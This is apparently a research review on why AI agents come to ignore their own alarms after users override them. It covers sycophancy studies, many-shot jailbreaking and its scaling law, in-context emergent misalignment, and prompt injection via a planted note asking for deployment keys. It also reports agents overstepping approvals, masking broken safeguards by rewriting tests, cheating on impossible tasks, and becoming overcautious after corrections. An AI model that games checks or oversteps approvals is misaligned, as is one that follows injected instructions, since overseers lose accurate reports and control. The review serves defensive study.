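Training an easily swayed model to hold its ground may also make it resist people who are right. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 resisted both users and trustworthy sources, while Sonnet 5 readily followed both. Some of Opus 5's resistance lowered its accuracy, because on half of the questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Although Sonnet 5 was more deferential, it better distinguished trustworthy sources from users' unsupported opinions, with a d-prime of about 1.3 compared with 0.2 for Opus 5, if following the source counts as a hit and following the user as a false alarm.

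Two models differ in many ways, and Opus 5 may simply have been more confident in its answers, so Shapira and colleagues also looked at changes within each model. They added system prompts that warned against deferring to the user but did not mention other sources. For two small open models, they also tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs. When models adopted the user's answer less often, they also adopted the trustworthy source's answer less often. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

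To find out why, they went into the weights of the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic answers from each and scored every weight w by the average of

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic answer. This estimates how much the loss would rise, making the answer less likely, if w were zero. They set aside the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest scorers among the rest, out of billions.

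Zeroing targeted weights in Llama reduced the share of answers it changed when a user challenged them from 84.7% to 48.6%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The targeted zeroing left performance on most other tasks close to its original level, but it also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources corrected a real mistake. A reliable source's correct answer raised Llama's log-odds for that answer by 6.14 before the zeroing and by 2.86 after it. The effect of a user's false claim fell less, from 5.59 to 3.63. The tradeoff was better in Qwen, which lost about a quarter of its response to the source's correct answers and about two fifths of its response to the user's false ones.

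Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples about reliable sources, with no user opinion. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

Training a model to resist pushback can also make it less likely to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when the user pushed back without evidence, then tested whether they would still correct a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note. On one fact-checking dataset, the training cut Llama-3.1's rate of giving in by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut its rate of correcting itself from the note by 53.7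 points. Training on both skills together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Llama-3.1 and Gemma each failed to improve on both skills on one dataset out of four, Llama-3.2 on two and Qwen3 on three.

A likely reason is that a user who is right and a user who is wrong often say the same thing. If the training examples all show a mistaken user, a model can do well on them by giving every challenge less weight. Overrides are especially likely to be discounted this way. "This is fine, go ahead" contains no evidence, so it looks like the unsupported pressure that the training teaches models to resist, even though the programmer has a good reason that she didn't type. If she wrote "Ana wrote this, I asked her to" instead, the agent would have a reason to weigh and could tell which note she meant.

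But models may undervalue such reasons when a user gives them. When Ma and colleagues presented the same reference note as the user's own opinion, all four models corrected themselves less often, even before any training. Llama-3.1's correction rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%.

Lee's results suggest that the trade-off is partly a product of short answers. Lee trained a probe to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. This worked when replies were short, which suggests that a single tendency to change answers lay behind both. With long replies, the probe added nothing to what the model's initial confidence already predicted. Shapira and colleagues had asked for only the letter of the chosen option, so their models may have looked more rigid than they would in a conversation. However, Lee did not manage to reduce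 the bad changes without also reducing the good ones. The most effective adjustment to Qwen3-4B's activations stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but cut corrections of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. That test did not let the model reason before answering, and all of Lee's models were small, so it is unclear whether a large model that reasons at length faces the same trade-off.

### When the user is right and the subject is security

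The main objection to applying these findings to the programmer is that she differs from the users in the experiments. Most of those users are wrong and argue about facts on which they have no special authority, whereas she is right and is talking about her own project. She is also giving an instruction, not only making a claim. Under Anthropic's rules, the user is one of the parties the model acts for, so an agent could have good reason to proceed even if it doubted her judgement.

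Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to her case in *Recalling Too Well*. They simulated a conversation in which a user discusses a scientific or moral question with an assistant, then put the question to a model that had either the full conversation or a memory system's notes on it. When the user had been right, the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one on 38% to 43% of the scientific questions and 72% to 87% of the moral ones, depending on how it received the earlier conversation. The moral figures rest on few questions because the models got most of the moral questions right unaided. GPT-5.2, for example, got about 95% of them right.

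When the user had been wrong, the full conversation misled the model much less often. The model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one on 1.5% of the scientific questions and 6.1% of the moral ones. With notes from Mem0, one of the three memory systems, the rate on moral questions was 41%. Mem0 had mostly saved what the user believed and dropped the assistant's objections. Summaries that kept both sides lowered that rate to 12.8%.

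How the disagreement ended also mattered. When the assistant had criticized the user's mistaken view, Mem0's notes later led the model to the wrong answer on 42.1% of the moral questions if the user hadn't backed down, but on only 6.9% if the user had admitted the error. With the full conversation instead of the notes, the rates were 5.3% and 0.9%. Models can therefore use a record of who turned out to be right, and in the programmer's session that record shows the agent conceding three times.

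But Bensal and colleagues always returned to the question the user had discussed. If a model gives the right answer about a drug because the user explained it earlier, that doesn't necessarily mean it treats the user as reliable, much less that it treats its own objections as unreliable. The equivalent for the agent would be to leave the same configuration file alone the next time it encounters it, which is the narrowest and safest reading of an override. None of these experiments tested how a model handled one matter after a user had correctly overruled it on another.

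Their percentages don't apply to overrides either, but the basic finding does. Models often give up an answer after an unsupported sentence from someone with no special knowledge, and they give more weight to sources that seem more likely to know. The programmer is more likely to know than any user in these tests, so premise 2 seems to hold for ordinary notes like the first three. It may hold even for models that resist other kinds of manipulation well. *Position*, a paper on AI tutors, reports that models that can resist attempts to switch the context can still give in to a student who says "my notes say I'm right".

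Even if agents were made less deferential, they could still drift by learning from examples in their context. After the cuts to their weights, the two open models responded less to users' claims but were no worse at learning from examples. When Shapira and colleagues gave them a few labelled examples in which words like "foo" and "bar" stood for categories, the models worked out the meanings about as well as before. Each time a user overrides an agent's alarm, the context gains both the user's claim that a note is harmless and an example of the agent raising an alarm and then carrying on.

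## How earlier turns become a pattern the model continues

After three overrides, the agent's context contains three episodes in which it raised an alarm and then carried on. A language model learns in training to continue the patterns in a text, so these episodes can act as examples even if nobody intended them to. Premise 3 depends on how strongly a few such examples affect what the model does next.

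Agents tend to copy their own earlier turns. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on eight simulated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. On average, the models did worse with their full history than when the researchers regularly cleared most of it. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with the full history and 68.9 with clearing. The researchers also measured attention, which governs how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Attention to the model's own earlier replies grew steadily during the conversation, while attention to the user's messages stayed about level. When the model wrote the tenth word of a reply, for example, much of its attention to earlier replies went to the words around tenth place in them.

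Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia. Attention patterns can't prove that copying caused the lower scores. But when they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the moves it would have made with a shorter history, the parallel attention pattern weakened and the average score with clearing rose to 72.5. The same training hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B. None of the tasks involved safety.

The programmer is at risk once the agent starts carrying on without first stopping to alert her. Copying the three episodes exactly would not put her at risk, because the agent would stop at the fourth note too and she would see that someone was asking for her deployment keys. But once the agent skips that step, each note it passes without alerting her adds an example with no alarm in it, and by the end of a long session these examples could easily outnumber the overrides.

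### Hundreds of harmful examples

The best-known evidence that examples in a context can overcome safety training comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions and answers. They presented these as a fake earlier conversation between a user and the target model, then added one more harmful question. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. In a comparison of five models, about 128 examples were enough to make all of them give the undesirable answers to questions about malign personality traits.

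The effect followed a power law. If n is the number of examples, then on average

−log P(harmful answer) = Cn^(−α) + K.

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give the harmful answer, and it is zero when the model is certain to give it. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly added examples make it more likely, and K is the resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds. When K is zero, each doubling of n multiplies the left side by 2^(−α).

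Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised C but left α roughly unchanged. Training on many-shot attacks had the same effect. The table illustrates this with invented values, where α is 0.5, K is zero and training doubles C from 20 to 40.

| Harmful examples | Chance of a harmful answer, C = 20 | Chance of a harmful answer, C = 40 |
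|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001% | practically zero |
| 30 | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| 256 | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 54% | 29% |

With these values, the attacker needs four times as many examples after training to get the same result, but can still succeed by using enough of them. In the first column, the chance of a harmful answer rises more than two-thousandfold between three and thirty examples, yet a tester who sampled twenty replies would probably see no harmful ones. For this reason, Anil and colleagues measured probabilities instead of only counting harmful replies.

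Changing the prompt worked better than training. With 205 examples in the context, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests involving deception. Putting a written warning before and after the examples reduced that to 2%, but adding examples of the model refusing harmful questions only reduced it to 54%. The alarms in the programmer's transcript are also examples of the model objecting, so if a model learns mainly from the compliance that follows, they may not protect her much.

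Other findings are more reassuring. Examples only about discrimination failed to make the model answer questions about deception, while examples from many topics worked about as well as examples about deception. The programmer's overrides are also narrow, since they all concern colleagues' notes on one project. And the attack's examples all show the model doing something harmful, whereas hers show it doing something she was right to ask for.

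### A few harmless ones

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested whether harmless examples have the same effect. The researchers filled the earlier turns of a conversation with 4 to 128 examples of a model helping with requests, some harmless and some harmful. Then they asked one of 1,404 harmful questions. Harmless and harmful examples were not interchangeable in any of the four models, as they would have been if the examples taught the model only that "the assistant complies".

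To see what harmless examples did on their own account, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples, N_h, at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones, N_b. They fitted

logit P(comply) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive β₂ means that harmless examples make the model more likely to answer a harmful question. It was −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B, so 31 harmless examples cut the odds of a harmful answer roughly in half. OLMo-3.1-32B showed no reliable effect. Only GPT-OSS-20B moved in the direction that would worry the programmer, with a β₂ of 0.03, and there 31 harmless examples raised the odds by about 12%. That model answers about 10% of the harmful questions without any examples, so the rise amounts to roughly one percentage point.

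Dai and Patel suspect that harmless examples cue Llama and Gemma to act as the helpful and harmless assistants they were trained to be. The effect of such examples seems to depend on training. In the published version of OLMo that had been through supervised fine-tuning alone, 31 harmless examples raised the odds of a harmful answer by about 37%. The effect disappeared in the version also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Harmless requests might therefore weaken an agent's resistance more if its model lacks that second stage of training.

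Most of the harmless examples were everyday chat that never looked dangerous, whereas an override concerns something that did. Dai and Patel partly covered this by repeating one test with harmless requests that sound harmful, and again the models did not treat them like harmful ones. But nobody in these conversations raised a concern and then withdrew it. An override shows the model that its own judgement was wrong, which a series of helpful answers does not. The halved odds are therefore not good evidence that overrides make an agent safer.

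The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, Gemma's rate of answering harmful questions was 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. The gap was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo. If overrides work in a similar way, three of them just before the attacker's email would weaken the model's resistance more than three from the morning.

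Models can also copy the form of earlier replies without copying the decision. When every example answer began with "Answer:", Llama started 86.9% of its refusals with the same word. An agent might likewise copy the brisk style of its last few turns and still refuse to send the keys.

### Behaviour to continue, or text to consult

So far, all the examples have appeared as the assistant's own turns. The programmer's context also contains the notes, which arrive as tool results, and a model may not learn equally from both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by showing a model the same harmful answers in different forms.

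Liu and colleagues were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model that picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated matters. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning, but a few examples in the context can also cause it. Liu and colleagues took eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They presented the same words either as answers from an assistant, with a space left for the next answer, or as excerpts from documents. They then asked the model 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. A second model scored each reply, and they counted a reply as misaligned if it was coherent but scored under 30 out of 100 for alignment.

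Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies to 30.6% of the questions after the financial advice appeared as an assistant's answers, and to 0.6% after it appeared as documents. For sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The rate was higher after the assistant's answers in all ten sets of advice tested for each topic, and the gap barely shrank when only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime were counted. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended breaking off all contact with friends and family at home if it had seen the assistant's answers, but suggested learning a few phrases of the language if it had seen documents. Human raters who didn't know which version they were reading found about the same gap.

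Liu and colleagues used one set of financial advice and changed the presentation one part at a time to find out which part mattered.

| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Assistant's answers, with a space for the next one | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
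| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

The harm depended on whether the context presented the advice as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout had no effect by itself. The document version became the most harmful once the user told the model to continue in the same way.

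Another experiment is closer to an agent's session because it used real conversation histories instead of pasting everything into one message. The advice appeared either in the assistant's earlier turns or in tool results. The user's last message sometimes asked the model to continue the earlier pattern.

| Model and topic | Own turns, not asked to continue | Own turns, asked to continue | Tool results, not asked to continue | Tool results, asked to continue |
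|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the pattern wherever it appeared, while Grok followed its own earlier turns and largely ignored the tool results. The high figures are probably underestimates, because a human rater who checked a sample found many failures that the scoring model had missed. The rater found none in the sampled replies where nobody had asked the model to continue.

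The programmer's session looks most like the first column. Her agent wrote its earlier turns itself, and she hasn't asked it to keep up a pattern. When she says "go ahead", she is telling it to finish the current task. "Treat the rest the same way" would be much closer to the instruction Liu and colleagues used, and a busy user might well say it after the third interruption.

Her agent's earlier behaviour was also good, and good behaviour did no harm in these experiments. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reckless advice with sensible advice of the same length, Gemini gave no misaligned replies, even when told to continue in the same manner. With the reckless advice and the same instruction, 54.3% of replies were misaligned for each topic.

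This is good evidence that an instruction to continue isn't dangerous by itself, but it is weaker evidence about overrides. Sensible advice stays sensible when a model extends it to new questions. But an agent that was right to set the warning aside for three harmless notes could do the same with the fourth and send the keys. None of the experiments used examples like this, where the earlier turns are faultless and the harm comes from the new note.

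### How many models, and how many examples?

Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tried showed no such effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in either version. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap after examples of false beliefs and almost none after financial advice. Most of the open-weight models refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. However, the three leading models were tested on only 32 replies per version, so their true rate of misaligned replies could be as high as about 9%. That rate would be high for prompt injection, where a single success can be enough for an attacker.

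A few examples may be enough to produce misaligned replies in susceptible models. Gemini gave misaligned replies 40.6% of the time after two pieces of financial advice and 39.7% after eight. With 32, the rate dropped to 9.4%, partly because the model began to refuse. This is nearly the opposite of many-shot jailbreaking, where five examples had no effect and hundreds were needed. The comparison isn't exact, because the many-shot study measured answers to plainly harmful questions, while Liu and colleagues measured bad advice on innocent ones. Liu and colleagues also used a single set of examples for this test, so the drop might come from the particular examples added or from the longer prompt.

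Still, the effect of a few overrides isn't necessarily small. Three might matter in one model but not in another. The power law doesn't help predict which models three would affect, because Anil and colleagues fitted it to examples of harmful behaviour and nobody has fitted it to overrides.

A plain instruction stopped the effect in Gemini. Liu and colleagues tested messages that told the model to continue the reckless pattern, which produced misaligned replies 40% to 56% of the time. When they added only a system prompt labeling the block of text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero in all four comparisons, with 105 replies in each. For overrides, a developer could similarly instruct the model to treat the user's earlier approvals as a record of particular decisions, not a policy for new material. However, the result came from fixed attacks on one model, and attackers who can revise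 their wording usually do better.

### Repetition or mere length?

A session with thirty overrides is also long, and length may weaken a model's defences regardless of content. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models in conversations far longer than those in most safety tests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, about either medical treatment or weapons. An automated classifier labelled 85% to 100% of the first replies safe, depending on the model and the request. The range was 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

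The simulated user's messages grew less openly harmful as the conversations went on, but the replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis think the model's earlier concessions may have encouraged later ones, which is the process premise 3 describes. They also point out that their design can't show this, because the number of turns, the repeated requests and the earlier concessions all increased together, and a classifier can rate a message as harmless even when it serves the same aim. Their simulated user was also an attacker, unlike the programmer.

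Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues found in *When Refusals Fail* (2025) that context length alone can change how often a model refuses. They gave agents harmful tasks and padded the context with as much as 200,000 tokens of random text, which contained no requests or examples of compliance. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, or to half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks throughout.

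A lower refusal rate didn't always mean more harm in these tests. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete the harmless tasks, so it couldn't carry out the harmful ones either. But refusal rates shifted in opposite directions in two models, so it is hard to predict how a long session will affect a third. Comparing an agent after thirty overrides with a fresh one would mix the effect of the overrides with that of session length, so the comparison needs a matched history of the same length.

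Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, argue that many-shot jailbreaking also depends mostly on length. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models, total context length mattered more than the number of examples or how harmful they were. Harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. This contradicts Dai and Patel's finding that harmless examples made a Llama model more resistant.

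The difference may come from the set-up. Kim and colleagues ran most of their tests with an opening instruction that already pushed the model to misbehave. Without that instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. They also used much longer contexts and only 50 harmful questions. Harmless text may weaken a model substantially only when something else is already pushing it to misbehave. If so, a long harmless session could matter to the programmer even if it never weakened the agent by itself, because the fourth note would supply that push.

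### Defences that fade and defences that don't

Length can also weaken the written warnings that worked well in the shorter tests. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) placed safety instructions in the system prompt of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and inserted passages from old books between the instructions and a jailbreak. With little text in between, the instructions defended about as well as the alternatives. As the researchers added more text, the protection shrank, until the model did worse with the instructions than without them. They attribute this to the model paying less attention to the system prompt as it moves further away.

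The alternative they propose doesn't sit in the context at all. A constitutional adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's processing of every token. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents in which an AI acts on the principles of Claude's constitution, and as many based on a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. They trained one set of extra weights on each collection and subtracted the second from the first, so that what remained reflected the principles and not the style of the documents. The model's weights W then become

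W + α(ΔW_constitution − ΔW_control),

where α is now a dial that the operator can turn up or down. The adapters kept working however much book text came before the attack. Against attackers who built up their requests over several turns, they improved the defence by about 30 percentage points, far more than system prompts did.

At the normal setting, the adapters raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, which would give the programmer more false alarms to overrule. The defence would help only if it reduced the effect of overrides by more than these extra overrides increased it. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test whether it does. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their attacks didn't include injections planted in tool results.

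Clearing the history is a cruder remedy. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, the best setting for this let twelve exchanges build up and then deleted all but the latest. It did about as well as replacing the old exchanges with a summary. An agent that did this would lose the pattern of alarms and overrides before it grew long. It would also lose the information that the comment in the configuration file is harmless, so the programmer would have to explain it again. To spare her that, the agent would need to keep a note of what she had approved and the limits of that approval.

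## When a permission is applied beyond its scope

Agents are poor at staying within the limits of an approval. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues had users dismiss requests for confirmation during trivial chores, then gave the agents far more serious work. Many agents stopped asking for confirmation on the serious work too, which is the kind of spread premise 4 describes.

### From a to-do file to a payment run

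The experiment had two stages. In the first, an agent worked on one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused development token. When it asked for confirmation, the user pushed back in one of six ways, for example with "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note about the user in a memory file. Each model went through all 120 combinations of chore and phrasing.

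In the second stage, the agent began a fresh session with a high-stakes task. Its context held either the note, the full transcript of the chore or no memory. In 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday life, a user made a request, and looking at the details revealed a reason to check with the user first. In another 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have exposed the problem. A model judge rated the median stakes at 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

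After one chore, which was to delete some benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and added "Just proceed." With that note in its context, the model sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Without the note, it questioned the account every time.

Liang and colleagues call an attempt unsafe if the agent acts without a check the situation required. Without memory, less than 1% of attempts by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were unsafe. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of tasks. With transcripts, it was 10% to 60% across the two models. Although all the chores were about coding, the unsafe rate rose about as much on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

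### Two ways to exceed a scope

An agent can exceed a permission's scope when it writes the permission down or when it acts on it later. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues define three sets of situations. For a conversation H and a memory m of it,

- sc(H) is the set of situations in which the user's permission really applies,
- sc(m) is the set that the memory covers as worded,
- sc_π(m) is the set in which the agent π acts on the memory.

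The agent's note m is too broad if sc(m) contains situations outside sc(H). The agent acts without permission in any situation x that is in sc_π(m) but outside sc(H). If x is in sc(m), the agent is following a note that was too broad; otherwise, it has applied the note beyond its wording.

An agent can cause harm just because its notes omit the condition on a permission. Suppose acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. An agent that follows its notes exactly does no harm if the note is "act without asking in c₀". If the note is only "act without asking", the agent does harm in every other context, even though the remembered behaviour is still correct for the original chore.

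The agents dropped conditions most of the time. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes broader than the instructions behind them, by an average of two levels on a five-level scale. Depending on the Claude model, 69% to 94% of notes stated a standing rule for future sessions. The agents also broadened the instruction when the user waived nothing and only said "you should prioritize speed here." Only 32 of 575 notes limited that request to the task at hand. The notes written after this request raised Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate to between 51% and 72%.

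Narrower notes were only slightly safer. Notes that the judge placed in the lower three levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, but its notes still made it less careful on every set of tasks. Developers therefore can't fix the problem just by checking the wording of notes, because agents also read narrow notes too broadly.

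### What the transcript does without a note

The transcript results are the most relevant to the programmer's session, because her agent has her actual words and the three notes they were about, rather than a potentially misleading summary. A transcript records the conversation without changing its scope, so any unwarranted action comes from how the agent reads it. The table averages results from the coding and everyday halves of the 200 scenarios in which the agent should have checked with the user.

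| Model | Unsafe with no memory | Unsafe with transcript | Unsafe with own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Most of these shifts are far larger than the conversation justified. If we treat stopping to check as a hit and assume that discrimination stayed the same, the transcript moved Sonnet 4.6's threshold by more than two standard deviations and Opus 4.8's by about 1.2. In the worked example, ten harmless texts justified a shift of only 0.2. Here the evidence was a single chore involving old files rather than payments. Fable 5's threshold moved by only about 0.4, but its unsafe rate nearly tripled.

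We can't confirm that only the threshold moved, because all 300 scenarios contained a problem. The experiment measured how often agents missed a reason to stop, but not how many needless questions they avoided.

The transcript was much more dangerous in the 47 scenarios where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. In these scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it had the transcript or its own note. On the 153 single-item tasks, notes did 4 to 20 times as much damage as transcripts in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Liang and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. The difference matters here because working through an inbox is also a run of similar small steps, although nobody has marked the programmer's emails as reviewed.

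### How close is a waived confirmation to an override?

In these chores, the user said a check was unnecessary and the agent carried on, so the exchange counts as an override. But "you don't need to keep asking me" is broader than "the comment is fine". It comes close to saying that the user does not want warnings, which the programmer never said. An agent that generalizes from the broader remark may not generalize from the narrower one, and nobody ran the experiment with single-item approvals.

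The way the agents received the transcript could have biased the results in either direction. It was quoted in a user message under a heading that described it as memory loaded at the start of every session, which may have encouraged the agents to treat an old remark as a lasting preference. In a live session, the earlier exchanges would be the agent's own turns, which may influence it more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on reckless advice, Grok followed a pattern in its own turns far more than the same pattern in tool results. A live session might also contain many overrides, whereas each transcript contained one.

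The scenarios were also designed to expose the failure. The harmful element was always a plausible detail, such as an unfamiliar account number, which is harder to notice than a request to send deployment keys to an outside address. Five of the six models come from one company, so the large differences between them may not be representative of models in general.

These experiments had no attacker, which is their biggest gap. The agent failed to question a payment run that the user had asked for, whereas the programmer never asked anyone to send her keys. Her agent would be fooled by the fourth note only if it accepted an instruction from an email and also skipped a check. The results support premise 4 for some models but do not settle premise 5.

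### Ten correct repairs and one wrong one

Liang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the agents learned from their own work rather than from a user's remark. An agent found a failing test in a small code project. The code was correct and read-only because it came from an outside project that had deliberately changed its behaviour. The test still expected the old behaviour, so the right repair was to update the test. The agent did ten such repairs and kept a note as it went.

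The agent then met one of 50 cases in which the test was correct and the read-only code was broken. The broken code was always a safeguard, such as an access check or a rule about how long to keep records. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the fault. Liang and colleagues counted how often it instead masked the fault by changing the test to make it pass.

| Model | Masked with no memory | Masked with transcripts | Masked with own note |
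|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |

In one case, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to any unknown role. When the agents had notes, they masked this fault in 33 of 60 attempts, and 30 of the altered tests required that an unknown role be able to delete things. Those tests would fail if anyone later fixed the permission check.

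Transcripts did much less harm here than in the first experiment, raising the rate only for Sonnet 4.6. (Fable 5's rate of zero is weak evidence, because a safety filter ended 91% of its transcript sessions.) This is possibly because the repair transcripts showed why each repair was right, since the project history recorded the deliberate change, while "You don't need to keep asking me" gives no reason. If so, the programmer would limit the spread of her overrides by saying why each note is fine. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

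A note from a single session was enough for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 to mask more than half of the faults. The other three models masked about 10% or less after one session, though Opus 4.7 reached 70% after five. The rate didn't rise steadily with experience, since Opus 4.8 masked 41% after ten sessions and 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from only six notes, so one unusually bad note can change it a lot.

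The same notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by 4 percentage points. In both the Sonnet and Opus families, cheating increased more in the newer model. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%. But these figures count runs that hit the 300-message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%.

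Fable 5 also overgeneralized when a user asked for more criticism. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, all five Claude models wrote notes about being rigorous, then reported flaws in sound arguments. Fable 5 did so 54% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 60% of the time, compared with at most 4% without memory. Corrections can evidently make a model too strict as well as too lax. A user who complained about one missed attack might get many more false alarms.

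### Stretched approvals within one session

The permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a similar mistake within a single session. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this check as a second model that can approve or block the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, and let through 17% of 52 actions that really had gone beyond what the user wanted.

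In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had already agreed to. In one example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. In another, the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

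This is the most realistic evidence for premise 4, because real users gave these approvals during real work. But 17% of 52 actions is only about nine. Also, the model that applied the approvals too broadly was a separate checker judging another agent's actions, whereas the programmer's agent would be judging its own.

The check's design would both help and hurt the programmer. The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or any tool results, so injected text can't reach it. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to post secrets to an outside address. The check should block the post because the user never asked for it. However, the design also removes the context that limits an override, so the check would receive "This is fine, go ahead" without the note it was about. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages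 and the tool results, but the check then performed worse on cases of overreach.

Badly written notes can also be a problem in long sessions. When an agent's context fills up, its software often has the agent summarize the work so far and continue from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested whether such summaries contain approvals that nobody gave. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked on office and coding tasks with an exact record of what each user had allowed. At least 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss's contained a false approval. In an earlier round of tests, eight of nine false approvals either extended permission to delete one record to other records or described a pending request as approved.

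Chu also traced the sources of 42 later false claims of approval. In 18 cases, someone had withdrawn the approval. In 21, the agent had relied on a remark by someone with no power to approve anything, such as that changes to scheduled jobs don't need approval. The agents then acted on these claims. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and reran the next stage, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

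These rates are low, and the summaries contained false restrictions more often than false approvals (1.2% for Qwen and 2.4% for gpt-oss). Chu's agents also had no strong reason to expect leniency. An agent that had just been overruled three times might produce more false approvals, but Chu didn't test that.

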